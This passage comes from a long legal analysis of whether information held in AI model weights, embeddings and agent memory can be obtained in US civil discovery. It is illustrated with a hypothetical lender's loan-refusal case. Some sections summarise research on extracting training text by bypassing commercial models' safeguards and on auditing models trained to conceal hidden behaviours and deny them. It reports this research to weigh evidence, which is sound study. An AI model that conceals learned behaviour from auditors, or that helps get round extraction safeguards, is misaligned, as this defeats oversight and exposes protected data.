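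Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different approach. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate. But it says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, represented by mathematical objects, and that information can still relate to a person when it is encoded in a form only a machine can read. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set and that ordinary use would bring such data out, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the company "or another person" is reasonably likely to use.

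The opinion leaves the question to be decided separately for each model, and a company that claims its model is anonymous has to supply evidence. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one that a company has fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice so that it can imitate that person.

The two regulators also disagree about the legal consequences. Hamburg's regulator thinks a business may use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully, and that people can demand access or erasure only for the system's inputs and outputs. The EDPB thinks unlawful training can affect whether later use is lawful if personal data remains in the model, and it expects a business that deploys someone else's model to check how the developer made it. In its view, the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of operating the model if the developer has made it truly anonymous.

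The EDPB's view now carries more weight than Hamburg's, because national regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of it, while Hamburg described its own paper as a contribution to debate. Germany's federal data protection commissioner also moved away from Hamburg's position when it opened a consultation on AI models in July 2025, stating that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

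### Deleting models and keeping files out of them

US authorities have sometimes acted on a model without deciding what its weights contain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did so in its 2021 order against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum agreed to a settlement order that required it to delete those photos, along with the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos and videos.

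The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete its models to take away what the company had gained from using data in a way it should not have. The order does not depend on anyone being able to recover a photo from the models. An order to delete a model is therefore weak evidence that the model contains the data, and the Everalbum order does not establish that weights are records.

The Kansas court in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, by contrast, assumed that a model may permanently absorb what people give it. That worry is reasonable, but a document typed into a chatbot goes into the context window, and perhaps a log. It reaches the weights only if the provider later trains on it. A contract that forbids training and requires the provider to delete the document promptly would therefore address much of the court's concern.

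A court can also justify a precaution with much less evidence than it needs to order production. A judge can order that a confidential file be kept out of a model because the model might retain the file and later output it, while a party seeking a model's contents has to persuade the judge that the model contains information to produce.

### What carries over to records

None of the European rulings binds a US court, and none interprets a statute about records. But the Munich court and the EDPB both asked whether someone can get the information out with suitable means, which is close to Rule 34's wording on a medium "from which information can be obtained". The rejected loan applicant's lawyer would therefore cite both, while the lender would cite *Getty* and Hamburg.

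Hamburg's practical objections would help the lender less than they help a company facing an outside attacker. A court order makes the testing lawful. The lender has or can hire the expertise, and it can compare the model's answers with the fine-tuning transcripts if it kept them. Hamburg also acknowledged that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce their training data under attack, and the lender's model is fine-tuned.

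*Getty* should not help the lender much either. Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts, but anyone may use the facts themselves. Suppose the model has learned to mark down applicants from one employer but cannot repeat a word of what the manager said. It then contains exactly the information the applicant is looking for, without containing a copy of the remark. Data protection law leaves a similar gap, because a tendency to mark down a whole workforce may not identify anyone in it. A regulator could correctly call the lender's model anonymous even if it contained a great deal of information about how the lender treats people.

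Findings that a model does contain information apply only partly to evidence. The EDPB counts even inaccurate details as personal data if someone can extract them from a model, because a false statement about a person can harm them. A court looking for evidence needs to know whether the statement is true, or at least whether the lender's staff ever made it. In GEMA, this was easy to settle because anyone could compare the chatbot's version with the published lyrics. If the transcripts do not survive, the applicant has no such original, and nobody can properly check the model's output.

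Regulation B's duty to keep records adds a further condition, that the lender must have used the recorded information in evaluating the application. A ruling like the one in Munich would help show that training on the manager's remark recorded it, at least if the model can repeat the text. It would not show that the remark affected this refusal, even though the model computes every answer from its weights.

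### Arguing it both ways

A company benefits from saying that its weights contain none of the information the model learned when a songwriter sues, when a customer asks for erasure, or when an opponent seeks discovery from the model. In other situations, it benefits from saying that they do contain it. It might resist handing over its weights by arguing that the other side could extract customers' details or trade secrets from them. Or it might have deleted its transcripts and want to tell a judge that the information still exists in the model. The lender in the example could be tempted to make all these arguments in a single case.

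In US courts, judicial estoppel can stop a party that won on one position from later taking a contradictory one. It would probably apply to few of these companies, because it generally requires a clear inconsistency and their positions are often compatible. For example, a model can contain no copy of a newspaper article under copyright law and still output a customer's address. Courts also usually consider whether an earlier judge accepted the first position.

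A company will find it harder to change its factual claims from case to case than its legal positions. If a developer's expert swears in a copyright case that nobody can extract training text from a model, the developer will struggle to argue elsewhere that releasing the same weights would expose its customers. An opponent can often use a company's earlier statements as evidence against it, whether or not estoppel applies. Judges could make those statements easier to use by refusing to accept general claims about what "the model" contains and asking instead which information is at issue, what methods the company tried to extract it, and how often those methods worked.

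## How much of what a model has learned can be recovered from it?

Anyone with access can read an agent's notes and the passages in a retrieval store, but text is harder to recover from embeddings and weights. Researchers have spent several years testing how much they can recover. They do fairly well with embeddings, at least for short passages. Results for weights range from an entire novel to no text.

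### Turning embeddings back into text

Morris and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that people can often recover a text from its embedding. Some organisations delete the text and keep only the embeddings because they believe this is impossible. In the paper's method, Vec2Text, one model proposes a text for the stored embedding. The software computes the embedding of that guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to revise the wording. The cycle repeats until the guess stops getting closer. The method recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes, and in its best setting it recovered 92% of 32-token inputs (roughly two dozen words) exactly.

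Vec2Text has to train new models for each kind of embedding. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced a method that avoids this and recovers the key meaning of a text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, November 2026) tested Vec2Text on newer commercial embeddings, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capital letters and stray spaces, Vec2Text exactly recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from an OpenAI model's embeddings, and 18.5% and 31.6% from a Mistral model's. The health questions may have been easier because so many of them begin the same way. The tests allowed only five rounds of correction and used different texts, so the lower figures don't show that newer embeddings are safer than those from 2023.

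Most of the failed reconstructions were still close in meaning to the original. That might not help the rejected loan applicant, because a reconstruction that names the wrong employer would score well on similarity but be worthless as evidence. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names and numbers were recovered correctly. Passages in a real retrieval store are also usually a paragraph or longer, so an expert should expect fewer exact recoveries than in these tests.

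If the lender deleted a passage but kept its embedding, the expert can check the reconstructed text by embedding it with the same model and comparing the two embeddings. A near-perfect match suggests that the wording is right or very close. A model's weights don't include a stored embedding of each training text, so the expert can't check text recovered from them this way.

### What counts as memorising

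*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's ability to output a text does not prove that it has memorised that text. A model may correctly answer a sum it never saw in training because it has learned arithmetic. People can also get a model to output almost any string if they choose the prompt carefully. In both cases, the output is weak evidence of what the training data contained.

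They define memorisation by compression instead. A model has memorised a text to the extent that having the model lets someone store the text in fewer bits. This is measurable because a language model assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is p, a standard coding method can store the text in about −log₂ p bits, so more probable texts take fewer bits. But an ordinary English sentence may be probable just because the model has learned the language.

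To remove that complication, they trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. A choice among 2,048 options carries 11 bits, so a string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model can encode one of its training strings in 100 bits, it must have stored the other 604.

Morris and colleagues did this with small GPT-style models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). As they added strings, the total a model memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

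### How much an adapter could hold

If the lender's fine-tuning produced an adapter with 20 million parameters, the adapter could hold 72 million bits, or 9 megabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter. That is roughly 1.5 million words of plain text, and more with compression, since English compresses well. The manager's remark would take up fewer than a hundred bytes.

This is a rough ceiling that may not apply to a real adapter. Morris and colleagues trained whole models from scratch, whereas an adapter has to work through a model whose other weights stay fixed. They also trained for a million steps, much longer than a typical fine-tuning job. The figure of 3.6 is also only one estimate. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sums up earlier estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits, while a similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8, which would reduce the adapter's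 capacity to 2 megabytes. The true limit could also be higher than any of these measurements, because training may not find the most efficient way to store information.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) directly measured the capacity of LoRA adapters, the most common type, and found that they held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter on a small model. At that rate, the lender's 20 million parameters could hold 5 to 8.5 megabytes. The amount depended on which parts of the model the adapter modified, so the size of an adapter file is only a loose guide to how much it holds. They did not test models above 1.5 billion parameters, and the lender's model could well be larger.

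So the adapter almost certainly has room for the remark, but that doesn't show that training stored it there. Tan and colleagues ran an experiment that is more useful for this question. They fine-tuned a model on invented personnel records that contained secrets, including random eight-digit numbers that each belonged to a named user. Each number carries 26.4 bits. When a number appeared once in the training set, and training went through the set three times, the adapter stored 4.5 bits of it on average, which is like narrowing about 90 million possibilities to 4 million. The adapter stored 18.9 bits when the number appeared four times and 23.8 bits when it appeared sixteen times.

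Those results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on the correct answers. When the model was instead trained with a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards its successful attempts, the adapter stored nothing about the secrets because the model almost never guessed one.

The manager made the remark once, so its exact wording may have affected the weights only slightly. But the agent read the merged summary in its sessions after 1 April. If the transcripts include what the agent read, the line "applicants from this employer: higher risk" could appear in the training data hundreds of times. The summary would then be much more likely to be retained in the weights than the remark it came from.

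Tan and colleagues point out that these figures describe what an adapter stores, which is not the same as what somebody can extract.

### Getting books out of models

The best evidence on extraction comes from books, because researchers can compare the output with a published text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first half, and calculated the probability that it would produce the second half exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book.

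A passage counted as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gives each token in a 50-token continuation a 90% chance would produce the whole continuation only about 0.5% of the time. The same test on books published after the models' training found nothing close to the threshold, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. In one novel from 2025, the most likely passage had a chance of about one in 10 quadrillion.

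Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from the collection, but almost all of *1984*. It had also memorised the first Harry Potter book so thoroughly that Cooper and colleagues regenerated nearly the entire text from the first few words. The same model had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. An expert's testimony that models memorise under 1% of their training data could therefore be accurate on average even if the model had memorised nearly all of the document in dispute.

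Longer prompts also recovered much more text. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Tests that require an exact match also miss text that a model can reproduce with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the exact passage had no measurable chance of appearing, while versions within a few edits of it had a combined chance of 86%.

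These tests require the tester to already have the text, which is a drawback for the loan applicant. Tests on business records have the same requirement. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) fine-tuned small models on emails from the energy company Enron and tried to extract phone numbers by supplying the words that came before each number. If the lender still has its transcripts, an expert can run this kind of test on the manager's remark. The applicant could then read the remark in the transcripts, but the test would still help to show that training had put it into the model. If the transcripts are gone, the expert has to guess the words that led up to the remark.

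Companies add safeguards to commercial models against reciting copyrighted text, but these do not remove the text from the weights. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1, but not for Gemini or Grok. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank them.

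Fine-tuning can also bring out text that a model would otherwise refuse to produce. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which all decline to recite long extracts when a user asks directly. After being fine-tuned on some of an author's books, the models could reproduce passages from that author's other books word for word, in tests covering 81 books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) stresses that the reproduced text comes from the model's earlier training, not from the new data. The technique would be awkward to use in a lawsuit because it changes the model under examination. An expert would have to work on a copy and show that the extra training had not introduced the evidence.

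### Facts that no training document states

A model can also learn facts that its training data implies but never states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between "City 50337" and various known cities. No statement identified City 50337, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. The model could then say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food. In another task, the model was trained on the results of single coin flips and learned to state how biased the coin was.

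The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples directly into the model's input, without fine-tuning. The model did worse this way, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had worked out the answers during training rather than when asked. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on every task they gave to both, but neither was reliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the mathematical functions in the tests.

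Later research has found the same ability in a more worrying form. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on examples of insecure code and then said "The code I write is insecure", although it had only seen the code. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats this and the City 50337 result as instances of one skill, inferring a common pattern from many separate observations.

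This could matter a great deal to the applicant. Suppose the manager had never said anything, but the lender's transcripts included several hundred decisions in which the employer's staff did badly. A model fine-tuned on them might learn to mark down applicants who worked there, and might even be able to state the rule. A lawyer who searched the transcripts would not find the rule, because no transcript contains it, but could confirm it by counting refusals by employer in the lender's records. I would not expect a model to learn and state such a rule every time, because the experiments used thousands of examples on one narrow subject, and a lender's transcripts are much messier.

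### Asking from the right direction

A model may have learned a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. The best-known example is the "reversal curse", which Berglund, Tong and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts, they fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model that had learned the fact in this order could not reliably name the director when given the film.

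The problem has shrunk since then but has not gone away. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original text up to that fact and letting it continue, and whether it could recall the fact by asking questions in both directions. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the forward questions and 74% of the reverse ones about facts it had stored. When it could reason before answering, the gap fell from about 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than forward ones when the model only had to pick the answer from a list.

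The lender's summary names the employer first and then gives the risk. A model that learned it might correctly answer "How risky are applicants from this employer?" but fail to answer "Which employers' staff are high risk?" An expert should ask both questions, and should also ask the model to choose from a list of employers. The model could choose correctly by guessing, so the expert should put the same questions to the model without the lender's adapter. If that version picks the same employer, the preference did not come from the lender's fine-tuning.

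### Searching for something hidden

So far the tester has known roughly what to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it, then asked an auditor to find it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The method that helped the auditor most in every setting was to write the first words of the model's answer and let the model finish it. This requires control over how an answer begins but no access to the weights.

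Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditors on a larger scale, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and were trained not to confess to it. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

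| What the auditor could use | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Ability to send messages and instructions | 35.5% |
| Chat and many answers with supplied openings | Control over how answers begin | 51.6% |
| Chat and many user messages written by the model | Control over the input format | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | Control over the input format | 58.0% |
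| Chat and an adjustment meant to make the model more honest | The model's internal workings | 22.3% |

The idea of having the model write the user's side of a conversation came from Marks and colleagues' 2025 work on auditing. The three most successful tools used a second AI model to generate a wide range of prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

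Access to the model's internals helped less than one might expect. Some internal tools improved results on the easier models, but none matched the best prompting tools overall. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it, so a stronger auditor might do better. These results suggest that a court order to let an expert question the model could be more useful than an order to hand over the file. But the best tools need more control over the input than many commercial services offer, so the lender's provider might have to cooperate.

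How a model had learned its behaviour affected the auditor's success more than any tool did. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded on more than 80% of the models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. Models that had learned from example conversations were much harder to audit, and the lender's model was trained in a similar way, on transcripts of conversations. But nobody trained the lender's model to conceal its behaviour, and the *AuditBench* models would often disclose theirs when asked, before they were trained not to.

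### What an answer is worth

Suppose the expert asks the lender's model about the employer and it replies that a manager had called the staff poor risks. Even if a court admitted that reply, it would deserve little weight on its own, because a model that has no answer will often make one up. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, the leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Partial answers and non-answers made up less than 5% of responses, so most of the failures were wrong answers. However, the instructions asked for only a short answer, which may have made replies such as "I don't know" less common.

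Leading questions make a model's answers weaker evidence of what it has learned. If the expert names the manager and the employer in the question, a reply that repeats both is no evidence of what the weights contain. A detail that the expert did not supply is better evidence, especially if someone can check it. A model's explanation of why it refused a loan is also weak evidence, because it may not match what produced the refusal.

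For simple facts, the wording of a question seems to affect a model's answer less than people often suppose. Calderon and colleagues compared wording close to the original source with more natural wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. Changing the direction of a question, or supplying more of the surrounding text, had much larger effects. A model can also give different answers to an identical question, so the researchers asked each one eight times. An expert should likewise repeat each question and report how often each answer came up, including the answers that hurt the client's case.

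An audit that finds no hidden rule is also only modest evidence that none exists. Suppose a judge thinks there is an even chance that the lender's model has learned a rule against the employer's staff. An auditor with the best *AuditBench* tool would miss such a rule 42% of the time, if the success rate carried over. If the auditor also never reports a rule that isn't there, finding nothing lowers the chance that the rule exists from 50% to (0.5 × 0.42) ÷ (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5), or about 30%. With ordinary chat alone, the chance falls only to 39%.

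An expert could do better by measuring the success rate on the lender's own system. The lender or its provider would add twenty invented remarks about invented employers to a set of similar transcripts, repeating each about as often as the real remark would have appeared, and then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on that set. The expert would try to find the invented remarks without seeing the list. If the expert found eighteen, failing to find the real remark would be fairly good evidence that the lender's model had not retained it, but if the expert found only three, that failure would be almost no evidence.

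## Can the information be reached by questioning the company or its AI?

The rejected applicant's lawyer can also question the lender. Courts usually obtain facts that nobody wrote down by making people answer questions under oath. A company cannot take an oath, so the civil rules require it to choose someone to answer on its behalf.

### Questions the lender must answer

Rule 30(b)(6) lets a party call a company as a witness and list the topics for questioning. The company picks one or more people to speak for it. According to the text in the Judicial Conference's *Proposed amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, Rule 30*, they "must testify about information known or reasonably available to the organization". LCJ, a group of companies and defence lawyers, quotes the drafters as saying they added the rule in 1970 to stop "bandying", in which one officer after another denies knowing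 something that somebody in the company clearly knows.

The chosen witness need not know anything about the topic beforehand, but the company must prepare its witnesses to give "complete, knowledgeable and binding answers", a standard repeated in *KS v. City of New York* (2025). Wang (2026), the magistrate judge in the dispute over OpenAI's logs, cited the same duty in an April order. In-House Defense Quarterly explains that preparation can mean searching the company's files, interviewing current and former employees, and trying any other available source. Taubenfeld, DuBose and Clark include documents that an outside company holds if the party controls them, which would cover an agent's notes on a provider's servers. Courts have enforced this duty, and Sidley describes an Ohio case in which the judge sanctioned a company because its head of information technology had reviewed only his own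 emails before testifying about its electronic data.

This helps with the applicant's earlier problem that the agent's summary no longer named the manager by 10 June. The lawyer can list the origin of the line about the employer as a topic, and the lender must then ask the staff who used the agent that spring. Taft's *Strategic Insights Into Corporate Representative Depositions* (2024) says that a company must take reasonable steps to educate a witness even if nobody there knows about the topic. The company need only make a good-faith effort, so if the manager has left and cannot be found, the witness can truthfully say that the lender does not know. But the Florida court in *QBE v. Jorda*, the case Taft relies on, warned that a company that gives this answer cannot normally supply the missing information at trial. The lender would therefore take a risk if it pleaded ignorance and later offered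 the model's own explanation of the refusal.

Rule 33 lets a party ask up to 25 written questions without special permission, and a company must answer under oath with the information available to it. The applicant could ask who could add to the agent's memory and which transcripts the lender used for fine-tuning. Morgan Lewis' *Evolving Discovery Strategies for the AI Era* (2026) advises companies to ask the people suing them about AI too, so the applicant should expect questions about any chatbot that helped with the loan application.

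A company may point to its records instead of writing an answer if both sides could find the answer there about equally easily. The lender could do this with the agent's notes, but not reasonably with the model's weights, because the applicant cannot run the model.

### Must the lender question its own model?

No court seems to have ruled on whether a company must query its AI to prepare a witness. The notes and the retrieval store are company files, so the lender has to search them, with or without the agent. It is unclear whether the lender must also query the agent for information that remains only in the weights.

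The applicant would argue that this information is "reasonably available" because the lender questions the model every working day. If a company may have to track down former employees, it has little ground to object to asking a model a few more questions.

The lender would first object to the cost. Asking the model a question costs almost nothing, but testing how often its answers are right requires an expert and perhaps a second round of fine-tuning. A judge could meet this objection by requiring a short list of questions and leaving the full test to whichever side wants to pay for it.

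Reliability is a more serious problem, because a witness who adopts an invented answer may commit the lender to something false. Employees can also be wrong, but an interviewer can ask them how they know, while a model's account of where its answer came from may be as unreliable as the answer itself. This is mainly a reason to use the answers carefully. The witness could report the lender's question and the model's reply, and say that no document supports the reply. The lender could also use the reply as a lead. If the model names a manager, someone can ask that manager, and little time is lost if the name is wrong.

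The lender might also object that querying the model creates new evidence. That argument is reasonable under Rule 34 but much weaker here, because all testimony is new and preparing a company's witness often means putting together facts that no single person knew. A judge should worry more that the lender would choose the wording and could keep asking until it got a convenient answer. Its lawyers would probably claim privilege over their prompts. The two sides could avoid some of this by agreeing on the questions in advance, since the deposition rule already requires them to confer about the topics, though Taft notes that they don't have to reach agreement.

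As with a request to test the model under Rule 34, a sensible judge would probably expect the lender to search its readable files and ask its staff first. If that left a gap on an important topic, and the lender had trained the model on relevant material, the judge could reasonably require the lender to ask the model some questions.

### Memorised and written information

Rule 34 lets a party request documents and stored data, while Rules 30(b)(6) and 33 let it request information. The difference matters because the nearest precedent for ignoring the form in which someone holds information comes from a statute that also uses the word "information".

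In 1993 three salesmen left a Seattle insurance agency for a rival and solicited the agency's customers. One of them, Darwin Rieck, testified that he knew his fifty largest clients well enough that he didn't need a list. The trial court found that the agency's written customer lists were trade secrets but awarded no damages for the fifty clients Rieck remembered. Rieck owed about $6,000, while a colleague who had done much the same owed $73,306.

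The Washington Supreme Court rejected the distinction between written and memorized information in *Ed Nowogroski Ins., Inc. v. Rucker* (1999). Chief Justice Guy reasoned that the state's trade secrets statute protects "information" and gives methods and techniques as examples, neither of which has to be on paper. He rejected an older "memory rule" that had let former employees use customer names they remembered, quoting a treatise's complaint that it puts "a premium upon good memory and a penalty upon forgetfulness". Courts in other states had disagreed about this, and some protected only written lists. Ohio's highest court later agreed with Washington's, according to Metzger and Hiller in *Trade Secrets and Former Employees*, and so did an Oregon appeals court, according to Orrick's *Making Memories* (2019).

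The applicant could argue from *Nowogroski* that a lender should not be better off because its lending rule is in a model rather than a manual. This argument supports questioning the lender fairly well, but it is weak under Rule 34 and Regulation B. Both make the form of the information a condition, so a court applying them cannot treat form as immaterial.

The facts were also easier in *Nowogroski*. Nobody doubted what Rieck remembered, because he had said so and the agency had its own records of those customers. The court only had to make him pay for using the information, not extract it from his memory. Guy also left former employees free to use their general skill and experience. It is hard to tell whether a model's tendency to mark down one employer's staff is more like specific information or general skill, because it may be a specific rule about the employer or a small effect of everything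 the model learned about credit.

### What the lender counts as knowing

Some disputes depend on whether a company knew a fact. Suppose the applicant told the lender's AI agent in a chat that they had changed jobs, no employee read the chat, and the system refused the loan because of their old employer. If the applicant had told a loan officer, the lender would normally count as knowing. Section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a business as knowing any fact that its agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. It makes exceptions for an agent who acts against the business's interests and for one who owes someone else a duty to keep the fact secret.

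Section 5.03 doesn't directly apply to the chat, because an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and owes them duties of loyalty, and software can't agree or owe duties. The *Restatement*, published in 2006, calls computer programs "instrumentalities" of the people who use them.

It would be odd for the lender to escape for that reason. A business that invites customers to send it news through a chat window has received what they send, just as it has received an unopened letter. The applicant can argue this without claiming that the software knows anything.

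Courts have so far readily held companies responsible for the information their systems give people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. But that case was about a statement the customer had read, which is easier to attribute to a company than information nobody at the company has seen.

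Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with knowledge more directly in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the outcome depended partly on whether one side knew the other was mistaken. Because the programs followed fixed instructions, the court looked at what the programmer knew from the time of writing the program until the trades. This approach would not help much with the lender's model, because no programmer wrote a rule about the employer.

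The legal scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law could attribute an artificial agent's knowledge to the company that runs it, much as it does with an employee's. That seems right for the agent's notes, which the lender can read whenever it likes. Applied to the model's weights, the approach could mean that the law treats the lender as knowing every fact the model absorbed in training, including facts that no one can get it to state. It would be fairer to attribute only what the lender could have found out with reasonable care.

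### The model's answers in court

An expert can question the model to show how it behaves or to prove that one of its answers is true. To show how it behaves, the expert could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the employer and check whether the model scores them differently. This test is useful even if nobody believes the model's answers. It is much harder to prove that an answer is true, such as a reply that a manager called the staff poor risks.

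Either way, the experts for both sides should work from an agreed plan. They need a copy of the version that was running on 10 June, with the same instructions and notes, and a log of every prompt and answer. They should also keep constant the settings that make a model's answers vary, although small differences in how the computers run the calculation can still change the wording. If the provider plans to retire the model, the applicant should ask the court early to have a copy preserved.

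An AI system can give different answers to the same question, as a New York court found in *Matter of Weber* (2024). A witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of investment losses and could not recall what he had typed. The judge put one investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three amounts, ranging from about $948,000 to just over $951,000. The amounts differed by less than half a percent, but the judge thought any variation cast doubt on the tool's reliability. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts the federal evidence rules, discusses *Weber* and *State v. Puloka*, a Washington murder case involving a video enhanced with AI. Both courts found that the AI evidence lacked general acceptance, the test some states use for scientific evidence.

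Anyone who offers a model's answer as evidence must also authenticate it, meaning show that it is what they say it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets them do this by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result, and Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify a computer's output in writing instead of testifying. A complete log should make it easy to prove that the model gave the answer, but not that the answer is correct, and critics say that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authenticity with accuracy. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses a warning from the committee's adviser that repealing the rule could affect how parties authenticate simpler machine evidence.

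Hearsay is less of an obstacle than proving that the manager made the remark at all. The rule against hearsay generally stops a witness from repeating an out-of-court statement to prove that it is true. The federal rules define a statement as something a person says, writes or does, so a model's output doesn't count. The manager's remark does, but the applicant wants to prove that the manager made it and that the lender acted on it, not that the employer's staff really are poor risks. That is not a hearsay use. The rules also generally allow a party to use against an opponent what the opponent's employees said about their work.

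Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, thinks the definition of hearsay should be changed to include AI statements, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, which no current rule squarely prevents. But Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that hearsay law is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Some of the exceptions would also be awkward to apply to software, such as the one that assumes people are unlikely to lie while they are still in shock.

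### Proposed Rule 707

The committee's own solution was a new Rule 707. Under Rule 702, an expert must already show that their methods are reliable, including any AI tool they use. But that requirement doesn't cover AI output offered without an expert. In the loan case, the lender might have an office manager give the court a printout of the model's explanation of the refusal. Rule 707 would require the lender to show that the output met the same reliability standard as expert testimony.

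The committee published a draft in August 2025. Some commenters thought it was too early for a rule, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering such evidence without experts. Many thought "machine-generated" evidence was too broad a category. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require notice to the other side. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

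Furman reports that the committee then decided to hear from technical experts in the autumn before seeking comments on the new version. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Federal judges therefore still have to work with the existing rules.

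The delay makes little difference to the applicant, whose expert would have to satisfy Rule 702 anyway. It helps the lender more, because an office manager can present a print-out without having to meet a clear test of reliability. The applicant could still ask the judge to exclude the print-out as misleading, or to apply Rule 702 to it as expert opinion.

LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, written for the committee's October 2026 symposium, also warns that the other side may be unable to challenge admissible AI evidence properly at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. The committee's draft note suggests pointing out inconsistencies, as a lawyer would with a human witness. This could work well against a language model, but the applicant's lawyer would need access to the model to ask it the same question twenty times and show the jury how often its explanation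 changed.

The draft note would also have judges consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A judge can already ask about these things when an expert testifies. If the lender had deleted the agent's earlier notes and training transcripts, it would have a harder time persuading a judge to trust the model's output about the refusal.

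## What happens when the information is erased or never written down?

If the lender has deleted its agent's earlier notes and the training transcripts, a judge can penalize the lender as well as distrust its model's account of the refusal. The lender may have to pay some of the applicant's costs, give up an argument or, at worst, lose the case. The penalty depends on when and why the lender deleted the material.

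### When the duty to preserve begins

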